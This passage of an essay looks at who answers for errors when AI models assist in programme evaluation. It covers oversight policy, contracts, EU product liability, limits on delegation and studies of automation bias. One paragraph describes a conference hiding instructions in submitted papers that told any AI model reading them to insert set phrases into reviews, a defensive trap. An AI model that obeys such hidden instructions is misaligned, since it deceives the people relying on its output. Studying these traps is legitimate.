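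In another of Elish's cases, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, so they had little practice at flying one by hand in an emergency. Under American aviation rules the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish observes that this rule has not changed for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying.

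Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be. She studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often the wrong party is blamed, and the Therac-25 is a counterexample. Its accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones form most easily just after a highly publicised event, before anyone has investigated the causes.

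The comparison with evaluators is imperfect too. The pilots of Flight 447 had four minutes and twenty seconds to respond. The lead evaluator has weeks, and she can ask for more time or refuse to sign, so she bears more responsibility than they did. The junior analyst's position is closer to the pilots'. He uses the tool he was given, can't move the deadline, and is the first person a director would think to blame. The signatory rule helps him by stopping the firm from passing the blame down to him, though it may make the lead evaluator a crumple zone instead.

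### When human oversight gives cover

Requiring a person to check a machine can also make people comfortable with a machine they would otherwise have rejected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining a standard for it. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, a factual claim that depends on experiments with reviewers. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge.

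As a result, agencies can promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to human review when critics raise its flaws. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support each job seeker gets. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raise its limitations, it describes the output as only a second opinion that staff must review.

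In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who cited sloppy investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but argues that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose to use such a system at all.

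Most of Green's evidence comes from tools that score or identify individuals, such as defendants awaiting trial. A judge can't look up whether a defendant would have offended if released, but the lead evaluator can open the transcript, so evaluators may be able to check more than Green's officials can. Green also thinks that even if checking were reliable, it would let leaders escape responsibility for their choice of system. This is harder to establish, because although officials in the Austrian and Detroit cases used human review as a defence, their agencies might have kept the tools without it.

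Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Under this rule, the labour department would have to show that a lead evaluator can find the errors in 60 machine-coded interviews in one day, which it probably couldn't. A public review for every evaluation would be far too slow, but a department could hold one review for each kind of task, such as interview coding, and reuse the result.

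### Peer governance at the World Bank

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which evaluates the Bank's own work, has tried to adapt its organisation to the problem. *Quality first*, which describes the group's strategy, admits that the analysts, data scientists and evaluators who do the work know significantly more about it than the team leaders and managers who check it. "The hierarchy can't be omniscient," the group's leaders write. Senior managers rarely admit this publicly, and the admission weakens the assumption that a superior's approval amounts to a check.

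The group responds by involving people who know how the work is done. A community of analysts, data scientists and evaluators already met to discuss which AI methods were working. The strategy gives this community a formal role in governing AI use, alongside a new AI Review Board. New or high-risk applications must follow specific protocols, and the group may decide not to use AI at all for very sensitive work, such as analysing interviews with vulnerable people.

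In the job-training case, a similar system might let the team use a model freely to sort the 200 background files, but require them to test it against human coding before using it on the interviews. The parents who left might count as vulnerable, in which case an analyst would have to read their interviews. A colleague who had coded interviews with the same model could warn the team that it tends to drop uncommon themes. The lead evaluator might not learn this from the transcripts she samples, and her director almost certainly wouldn't know it.

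The group is also building its own software on documents it controls, with checks built into the workflow. This reduces the number of parties involved, since one organisation decides what the tool searches and how staff review the results. The group publishes which model it used, how it validated the results, and its accuracy figures.

However, peers can be poor judges of one another. They share deadlines and habits, and may hesitate to criticise a colleague who will soon review their own work. The Independent Evaluation Group describes the Review Board's role as fostering a culture of responsible use, which does not make clear whether the board can stop a report or who is accountable if it approves a method that fails. In Bovens's terms, a forum needs to be able to impose consequences. A three-person consultancy would also struggle to copy the arrangement because it has no community of data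 scientists to consult, though it could perhaps pay an outside methodologist for a day.

### What the commissioner controls

The labour department doesn't use the model itself, but it decides much of what the lead evaluator can do to check the model's work. If the department awards the contract mainly on price, it rewards firms that skip the checking. Suppose two firms submit identical bids, except that one includes four days of checking and the other includes one. At 1,000 euros a day, the careful firm's bid is 3,000 euros higher, so the firm may lose the contract however conscientious its lead evaluator is.

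The department can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of checking days in the tender, so that firms compete on everything else. It can also ask how long the checks will take before setting the deadline. If the report is needed for the budget round in ten weeks, the department might drop some of the interviews, or accept a report without a recommendation, and have the team properly check what remains.

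The contract should also cover what happens when a tool fails its test. If the model's labels differ too often from the team's own on the twenty sample transcripts, an analyst has to code the other forty by hand, which might take two extra weeks. Under a fixed price, the firm pays for those weeks, so it has a strong reason to decide that the labels matched well enough. A clause that splits the extra cost between the firm and the department would make it much easier for the firm to report a failed test. Some public bodies have changed their contract rules on AI only after a report went wrong, but departments have good reason to add this clause before that happens.

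If the department requires the team to use the department's AI assistant, or gives it a machine-written synthesis of departmental files, the department should answer for those choices, because the team may have no way to test the assistant properly and didn't select the files. A department that knowingly buys a quick, lightly checked report should also answer for that choice. Buying such a report may be reasonable for a small decision, as long as officials record that they accepted the risk and don't later treat the report as though someone had checked every claim.

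Giving the commissioner more control is risky because the department also runs the course under evaluation. Its officials can properly decide how many days the team spends on checking, but if they also decide which interview themes to check, they shape the verdict on their own programme. A sensible contract would give the department control over time and money and let the evaluators choose what to check.

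### What toolmakers publish and what they disclaim

A toolmaker knows things about its product that no evaluator can find out in a few days of testing. In their joint statement, Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to follow RAISE and to explain publicly how their tools work and the terms on which they offer them. They also call on developers to publish the evaluations behind each tool, with a full account of the data they used for training, testing and validation, and to disclose the tool's strengths and limitations, including biases that come from the scope of those data.

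This would serve some of the purpose of Matthias's operating manual. The lead evaluator couldn't use it to predict the label on any one interview, but she could see how much the developer's test material differed from her own. If the developer had hidden this, much of the responsibility for a resulting error would go back to the developer.

Developers who ignore the call face no penalty, except that reviewers may choose another tool. The call also works better for a company that sells specialised review software than for one that makes a general-purpose model. The specialised company can publish a test of its screening feature. But if it built the feature on someone else's model, it may not know what data that model was trained on, and an update to the model could immediately make the test out of date.

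Suppliers' standard contracts usually shift responsibility towards the customer. Typically, the supplier offers the service "as is", warns that the output may be inaccurate, tells the customer to check it, and caps damages, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the consultancy has three subscriptions at 30 euros a month each, and the department demands back the 150,000 euros it paid for a worthless report. Under such a cap, the consultancy could recover at most 1,080 euros from the supplier, less than 1% of its loss.

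Suppliers have a fair argument for these terms. They sell the same service to millions of people, can't know which of them is using it to decide the future of a training course, and would have to charge far more if they insured every use. The argument is weaker for what they control, such as replacing a model without notice or concealing a known weakness. It is also weaker if they advertise reliable analysis and then disclaim it in their contracts, the same two-way defence that Green found among government agencies.

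### What the European directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for Defective Products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), will soon make software companies liable for some of the harm their products cause. It replaces rules from 1985. Software counts as a product even if customers only reach it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability towards the injured person.

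This will almost never provide a remedy for a bad evaluation, because compensation covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. The preamble expressly excludes "pure economic loss", which means a financial loss that doesn't follow from any of these. If the department renews a useless course or closes a good one because of a false finding, its loss is purely economic, so it would get no compensation, and nor would Matthias's stranded executive.

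Even without that exclusion, the department's claim would fail for other reasons. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out both a government department and a consultancy. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the preamble distinguishes this from being unfit for its purpose. A model that summarises interviews badly is unfit for its purpose but hardly unsafe. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so the finished report isn't one. The preamble isn't explicit about whether a model's generated text counts as information or as part of how the software performs, and courts may have to decide that in other kinds of cases.

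A trainee who lost her place is at least a natural person, but her lost wages count only if they result from injury or another kind of damage the directive lists. The list includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, but to claim for this she would have to prove that the model was unsafe and that it caused her illness through the report and the department's decision, which seems almost impossible.

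The new rules have not yet taken effect. They will apply to products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026, a date the EU recently clarified by correcting the original text (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can bring one under the new law. Member states must also write the directive into national law by that date. In September, Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and that five countries, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress. Germany followed on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, though its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

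Claims for financial loss therefore depend on contracts and on each country's general law of negligence, which the directive leaves unchanged. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill some of the gaps in ordinary liability law, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products. *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (Legal 500, 2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the commission's final report, so British law won't change soon.

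### Dividing duties by control

Defenders of the signatory rule reasonably object that sharing responsibility could easily be worse than unfairly holding the signatory responsible, which at least gives the department somebody to question. When the department asks about the missing parents, the consultancy can blame the model and add that the department chose the deadline, while the supplier can point to its terms. All of this may be true, but the department still has no answer.

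The usual response is to divide duties in advance according to who controls what. Matheson, an Irish law firm, advises makers of medical products to establish who can change each digital part that affects safety, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it, and to write contracts that reflect those responsibilities. An evaluation contract could set out the same responsibilities for each step that involves an AI model.

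The model labelled the trainee "low commitment" when she had really left for lack of childcare. Who should answer for that label depends on who could have prevented it. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through the coding without telling anyone, the supplier should answer for the change. If the team had time to compare the labels with human coding but did not, the lead evaluator should answer. If the team asked for a week to do the comparison and the department refused, the department should answer for the refusal. Telling these cases apart later requires a record of who asked for what and when.

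People could try to escape such a rule by avoiding control. A department might deliberately avoid asking how the team coded the interviews, so that it could say it didn't know. The product directive deals with a similar trick by treating a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, whether or not it does. If contracts defined control as the ability to act, a department that could have asked for the test results would gain nothing by not asking.

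The directive also aims to stop companies from shifting blame to one another. When several are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares itself. A distributor becomes liable if it can't identify a manufacturer or importer in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules were written for injuries, but the commissioner of an evaluation could use the same idea in a contract. The consultancy would answer to the department for the whole report, apart from conditions the department itself imposed, and would then have to pursue the supplier or anyone else at fault.

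This keeps one name for readers to question while allowing the people behind it to be held responsible too. It would put a lot of pressure on small consultancies, which can't negotiate with a large AI company and could recover only as much as the cap on damages allows. They could use models only for work they can check, or charge for the risk. Either way, the department would at least see what the cheap version had been leaving out. The department's own share of responsibility is harder to enforce, because the consultancy depends on the department for future work. The regional parliament or a public auditor would have to ask why officials refused the extra week.

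The trainees have no contract with any of these parties, and they cannot claim compensation for a lost course under the product directive. Only the department can easily give them a forum. It could publish the report before deciding on renewal, let former trainees object to how the report describes them, and promise a written reply from a named official within a month.

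## The view that some judgements should not be handed to a machine

The signatory rule and the shared rule both assign responsibility for the result on the assumption that a model will do much of the work. Other writers would first decide which parts of an evaluation a model may not do. Their central claim is that nobody can honestly answer for a judgement they never made. If the lead evaluator in the job-training case lets a model decide that the course deserves renewal, she can still sign the report and refund the fee, but she can't truthfully tell the labour department why she reached that verdict, because she didn't reach it herself.

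People defend limits on delegation for different reasons. Some think that whoever gives a verdict must have reasoned it through, others think that evaluation depends on relationships with the people it studies, and others think that certain information is too sensitive to give to a model. These reasons support different rules, and an evaluator could follow one rule while breaking another.

### Reasons that belong to the evaluator

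Jacob considers the ability to justify an analysis and explain the rationale for a recommendation fundamental to evaluation. He worries less about a single bad output than about evaluators gradually leaving more of the interpretation to their tools and hardly noticing. His example is an algorithm that rates an employment programme only by who is back in work after six months, and so misses any effect on people's well-being or sense of autonomy. The labour department's ten-point standard has the same limitation, but the officials who chose it can explain why, and they might reconsider if an instructor told them about a trainee who still has no job but has started applying again.

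Jacob wants a collective discussion of when to limit or prohibit AI, but he doesn't list forbidden tasks. He notes that the professional associations have yet to give evaluators specific guidance on when to do so.

One objection is that people adopt other people's judgements all the time. A judge may sign an opinion that a clerk drafted. If the lead evaluator tests the model's argument for renewal against the evidence and finds it sound, the reasons are now hers, wherever they came from. The objection seems right, and it defeats any rule that a model must never propose a verdict. But it doesn't apply to an evaluator who has read a persuasive draft and can repeat its reasons without having weighed them. So the argument from reasons mostly supports a rule that people decide first and consult the model afterwards.

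The Unjournal has a similar procedure. It requires eight hours of human work and encourages evaluators not to use AI for their overall evaluation, ratings or predictions. After they submit their own work, it aims to send them a leading model's evaluation of the same paper. They may then revise their work if they are confident that the model's evaluation reveals an important misunderstanding, and they should note the change. The Unjournal wants independent judgements, which is a good reason for the rule even if the model is excellent. If two evaluators took their ratings from the same model, readers would mistake one opinion for agreement between two experts.

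### Relationships with the people under evaluation

In January, the American Evaluation Association (2026) published a week of blog posts by students and faculty from the University of Victoria on generative AI and culturally responsive evaluation. Culturally responsive evaluators treat evaluation as a partnership with the community they study, and are expected to examine how their own background affects what they see. The posts are short personal reflections and don't necessarily represent the association's views.

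Parsons (2026) points out that evaluators are usually outsiders, and that communities may have good reason to mistrust them. He accepts AI as a tool but would not put it between the evaluator and the community. Young (2026) argues that this kind of evaluation depends on reciprocity, dialogue and shared interpretation, none of which AI can replicate. Bennett Campbell (2026) argues that a model may help to find patterns during analysis, but that people must work out what the patterns mean, ideally together with the community.

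Under Bennett Campbell's rule, a model could report that eleven trainees stopped attending in week four. The team would then ask the trainees what happened, and somebody might explain that the school holidays had just begun. This takes some of the judgement away from the lead evaluator as well as the model. If she coded all 60 transcripts alone and by hand, she could give her reasons for every label but would still have left the trainees out of the interpretation.

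The weakness of the relational argument is that it compares AI with evaluation at its best. In many evaluations, a consultant talks to someone for an hour and never meets them again, so there is little relationship to protect. Some people may find a machine easier to talk to. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 47% of 66 respondents felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. But 38% leaned towards the human interviewer and 20% towards the AI on a comparative question that the researchers call ambiguous. The analysis covered only people who finished the interview.

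*Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI with trained but non-expert human interviewers in short text chats. The researchers warn that their results don't show that AI can replace experts. They suspect, but haven't tested, that people have a substantial advantage in building rapport face to face. Neither study can show what an unemployed parent would tell a chatbot about why she left the course.

A later post in the American Evaluation Association's blog week also dissented, arguing that communities could build AI tools themselves instead of only having outsiders use AI on them. That would address part of Parsons's objection, though few communities with a twelve-week training course to assess will have the money or time to build them.

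### Information too sensitive to share

The most obvious reason for the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group to keep AI away from interviews with vulnerable people is that the transcripts could leak, but an organisation can reduce that risk by running a model on its own computers. Consent is a harder problem, because a trainee who agreed to talk to an evaluator did not agree to let a software company's model process what she said. The evaluator can ask for her permission on a consent form, but her answer means little if she thinks she could lose a place on the next course by refusing.

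Models may also make more mistakes about some people than about others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested this on interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The researchers found that the models' labelling errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. Simpler models trained on careful human labels made smaller and less biased errors. Since checking for bias requires some human labels anyway, the researchers concluded that it was probably better to train one's own model on those labels.

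They used ChatGPT and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models, so their results don't show how large the bias is now. The problem they describe could still arise with a better model. Suppose a model mislabels six of the 60 job-training interviews, all six with mothers who spoke through an interpreter. Its 90% accuracy sounds acceptable, but the report will be badly wrong about those women. A team can find such an error only by checking the labels separately for each group, and a check on a group of six can't be very precise.

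### Whether anyone could enforce these limits

The Unjournal can't observe whether an evaluator worked for eight hours. It asks evaluators to report how they used AI, ideally with links to their chats, but someone who wanted to cheat would leave out the chats that showed it. The Unjournal could ask for dated working notes or a short call about the paper, which would make cheating take more work. The limit on ratings is only encouraged, so an evaluator who ignores it hasn't strictly broken a rule.

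A firm ban on AI ratings would be even harder to police, because a rating is just a number. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers with those of The Unjournal's paid experts. The rank correlation on overall quality was 0.44 between the model and an individual expert (after a statistical correction) and 0.43 between two experts. A rating copied from the model would therefore look much like an expert's own. However, the model rated papers about six points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale, and it avoided the extremes. This pattern might expose someone who copied dozens of ratings, but not someone who copied one.

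Written text offers more evidence of AI use. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that two commercial detectors caught 98.3% and 95.8% of peer reviews written entirely by AI. But they also labelled as AI-written about 3% of the reviews that a person had written and a model had only polished. An evaluation office that allowed polishing but banned AI analysis, and relied on such detectors, would eventually accuse an honest evaluator, quite possibly one working in a second language.

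The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, tried a trap instead. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any model that read the file to include two specific phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and led the organisers to reject 497 papers. They concede that it may catch only the most careless copying. Such traps can also harm people who did nothing wrong. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer for another conference who initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompts. The labour department couldn't set this trap in the interviews, because the evaluation team records and keeps the transcripts itself.

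A rule about sensitive data is easier to enforce where an organisation controls the files. The Independent Evaluation Group could keep restricted interviews out of its AI software and log who opens them, although a determined employee could still copy a transcript into another tool. It would also need to define "vulnerable" before the interviews begin. Nearly every trainee in the job-training case has been out of work, so the team might restrict only interviews that mention violence, illness or immigration status. If the team leaves the definition until later, somebody will have to decide under deadline pressure, when it is quickest to classify nobody as vulnerable.

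### The case for delegating more

Sagmeister, the external evaluator who wrote the ALNAP commentary on UN evaluations, considers the work on guardrails necessary, but thinks the profession has paid far less attention to how AI should change the way agencies commission and run evaluations. A typical global UN evaluation takes 100 to 120 consultant days, costs 100,000 to 150,000 euros and includes more than 100 interviews. Sagmeister proposes that AI conduct many of the routine interviews and evaluators keep the few conversations where judgement and rapport matter most. When Sagmeister tested an AI avatar as an interviewer by giving it deliberately wrong answers, it stayed patient and eventually ended the conversation politely. Sagmeister still wants human researchers to interview the people a programme affects, because these interviews raise issues of trust, consent and power.

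Sagmeister argues in *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Where Can (Human) Evaluators Add the Most Value?* (ALNAP, 2026), the second half of the commentary, that analysis needs more human involvement than before. Models tend to smooth findings towards consensus and copy the promotional tone of policy documents, so teams should hold workshops to challenge the early findings. Evaluators would also stay on after the report, with milestones at three and six months, to press the organisation to act on it. The whole evaluation would take 50 to 65 external days, including 15 to 20 for follow-up, and cost 50,000 to 80,000 euros.

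Sagmeister therefore agrees with much of the case for reserving judgement for people, and mainly disputes how much of the routine work needs a person. The figures are estimates and look tight, since they leave roughly 35 to 45 days for everything up to the final report, including checking the machine's interviews and doing the extra analysis. Sagmeister also warns that agencies may keep the savings. Bennett Campbell likewise hopes that efficiency could free time for relational work, but this will happen only if commissioners put those days in the contract.

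Others argue that a human-only rule reduces accuracy. Much of this argument concerns *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter by 419 qualitative researchers. The researchers argue that only a human can do reflexive analysis, which treats the researcher's own perspective as part of the method. They also object to generative AI on grounds of social and environmental justice.

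Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, replies with two studies in which AI agreed with experts 96% of the time on 371 classroom transcripts and 92% of the time on 298 reports about youth programmes. In one classroom case, the AI counted a pupil's anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the researchers had to rethink their decision to dismiss it. Goh has an interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells AI analysis. His percentages also can't show that AI does better than experts, because the AI was scored against the experts' labels. High agreement can also be trivial. If 90% of interview passages have nothing to do with childcare, a model that never uses the label "childcare" will agree with a perfect analyst 90% of the time.

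Goh's better argument is that some work would not happen without AI. Two research assistants would have needed most of an academic year for the classroom transcripts if they had not used it. A poorly funded team that can't use AI may leave its interviews unread, which does little to help the people interviewed.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, would ask whether researchers working with machines produce analyses close enough to a human analyst's, and set aside whether the machines understand anything. In an earlier test, Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot whole sets of interviews. On one set, covering 12 parents and 21 practitioners, Copilot found no themes for the practitioners and fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli objects that the researchers asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt and barely tried to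 improve the result. He is probably right that a careful user would have done better, but a junior analyst with a deadline might well use the tool much as Jowsey's team did.

Some writers seek a middle position. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but thinks they don't justify rejecting all AI use, and would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. *Aiding Evaluator Ethical Decision Making About How and When to Use AI* (2026), by Mason, Melvin and colleagues, offers evaluators a six-step framework for deciding case by case.

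The remaining objection is that bans lead people to hide their AI use. Jacob thinks that people often hide it out of discomfort or shame, because AI seems illegitimate or too easy, and a ban would presumably add to the shame. The evidence for this objection is thin. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that AI-generated text in reviews for ten cancer journals dipped after the journals banned it in late 2023, then resumed its rise. This suggests that the ban had little lasting effect, but it doesn't show that the ban caused concealment, since nobody knows what the reviewers would have declared without it. Hundreds of reviewers broke ICML's ban even though nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, so allowing AI elsewhere evidently doesn't make everyone honest.

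### What better models would settle

If a model could label the 60 transcripts more accurately than any analyst, for every group of trainees, the worry about uneven errors would disappear, along with much of the practical case for human coding. Researchers could also establish the facts behind several other disputes. A department could randomly assign trainees to a human or an AI interviewer and compare what they disclose. An agency could compare declared AI use in teams with and without a ban, and check its accounts to see whether the savings paid for follow-up.

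Young and Parsons care about how evaluators treat people as well as whether they label them correctly, so no accuracy figure would answer their concern. People can reasonably disagree about whether a woman explaining why she dropped out is owed a human listener, or is owed a better course and it hardly matters who reads the transcript. The letter's claim about reflexive analysis is partly a matter of definition, because its signatories regard the researcher's perspective as part of the method. People can also disagree about whether the lead evaluator must have reached the verdict herself or need only be able to defend it. But if she took the verdict from a model, the department could test whether she can defend it by questioning her.

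A better model would not settle how much the gain among the long-term unemployed should count. The trainees have a fair claim to be heard before officials and evaluators decide.

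## Can a human reviewer find the errors?

People who review a language model's output catch some of its errors but miss many. In two recent studies, doctors corrected only about a third of the model's errors, while in a few other settings reviewers caught most of them. How well the lead evaluator can check the draft of the job-training report therefore depends a lot on her setting. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score reviewers against known correct answers. Most of it is newer than Green's 2021 paper, which argued against human oversight on the grounds that people mostly can't do the checking.

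### Doctors reviewing a machine's work

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors. A summary of the study, PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

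Twenty physicians is a small sample, but their task is much like reading a model's draft of an evaluation report. The text is fluent and mostly correct, and nothing marks the errors. A physician who approved every draft unread would have been right 14 times out of 18, and a success rate that high does not encourage close reading.

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts an older demonstration of this bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that a new AI product had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

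Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The trial had no group without access to AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also measured how well the physicians diagnosed the cases, not how many of the planted errors they spotted.

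The most informative experiment is about citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

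This raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% on average, because 110 wrong answers became right and only 23 right answers became wrong. But physicians often gave up a right answer when CORA's citations seemed to support a wrong one. In 25 decisions, the physician had the right answer, CORA had a wrong one, and none of CORA's sources seemed to support the wrong answer. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of them. In another 23 decisions, at least one source did seem to support CORA's wrong answer, and the physician kept the right answer in only eight.

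These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign convincing citations to wrong answers, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the difference is very large, and evaluators should worry about this kind of error, since a lead evaluator who opens a cited study and finds it roughly on topic may well stop checking.

We can calculate from the published counts that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, or about a third. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were after reviewing its answers, so removing the reviewers would have produced more correct answers. Exam questions suit a model unusually well, and nobody has shown that a model alone would do better on a verdict about a training course. But CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the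 best model even when the study came out, so a reviewer today may be checking a model that is right even more often. The assumption that a reviewer makes the work more accurate should be tested for each task.

### Where reviewers do well

*For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and other health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a big improvement for fairly little effort. A language model's errors may be harder to spot because they usually read well, while speech software tends to produce wrong words that often look odd on the page.

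*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, written by a language model, of the notes that patients take home. The auditors found one invented detail, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each produced a final note from that draft, and five removed the invented detail. The least experienced physician left it in. One error can't establish a detection rate, but the result is encouraging because the physicians clearly weren't approving everything.

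The largest favourable trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), tested a different technology, a model that reads images of lung tissue. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with its help, and in 120 of them the model showed a wrong prediction. Only 12 diagnoses met the researchers' strict test for harm from adopting such an error, while 477 changed from wrong to right.

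A pathologist can look at the tissue and form an opinion without the machine, which probably explains much of the result. This fits with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, which reports that people defer more to an AI's output as it gets harder to verify. The lead evaluator can likewise check the 58% and the 51% for herself by recalculating them from the employment data. But if she reads a summary of 60 interviews without having read a good number of the transcripts, her position is more like that of the physicians reading their drafted messages.

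If so, the same person could review one chapter reliably but not the next. The signature covers both chapters equally, so the labour department cannot tell from it which chapter was reviewed reliably.

### Experience, time and warnings

The mammogram experiment and the discharge notes both suggest that experienced reviewers do better. The review of medical education likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. This is a problem for consultancies, which tend to give the checking to junior analysts because their time costs less.

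A reviewer's attitude to AI may matter as much as seniority. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. A week before, most of them had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and the sceptics found errors more reliably. The participants were crowdworkers doing ten short items each, so the result may not hold for professionals. Still, a consultancy could, at no extra cost, give the checking to whichever colleague trusts the tool least.

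Evidence on time pressure is limited, even though much of the argument about responsibility depends on deadlines. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people stuck more closely to a machine's suggestion when they had less time to decide. The trial in Pakistan gave everybody the same 75 minutes, so it can't show what difference another hour would have made. Neither study tests anything close to the choice in the job-training case between one day of checking and three.

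Warnings seem to help. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted an AI's biases less when they were warned. A warning about the particular case is presumably more useful than a general one, because a reviewer can act on it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three models from different families produced the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about one to fourteen points.

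The evaluation team could copy the traffic light by running three different models over the 60 transcripts and having the lead evaluator start with the passages where their labels disagree. She would still miss any error that all three models made, such as taking early departure as a sign of "low commitment", because the light is green when the models agree.

What the model shows alongside its answer also matters. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it gave sources, they relied less on its wrong answers. This seems to conflict with the dermatology result, but the two can be reconciled, because a source protects readers who notice that it doesn't support the answer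 and misleads those who think it does. For interview coding, the lead evaluator would do better to ask the model for the passage behind each label than for its reasons, provided somebody reads the passages.

### Whether expecting to answer for it makes people look harder

A signature could improve a report by making the signatory more careful. The case for the signatory rule depends heavily on this empirical claim.

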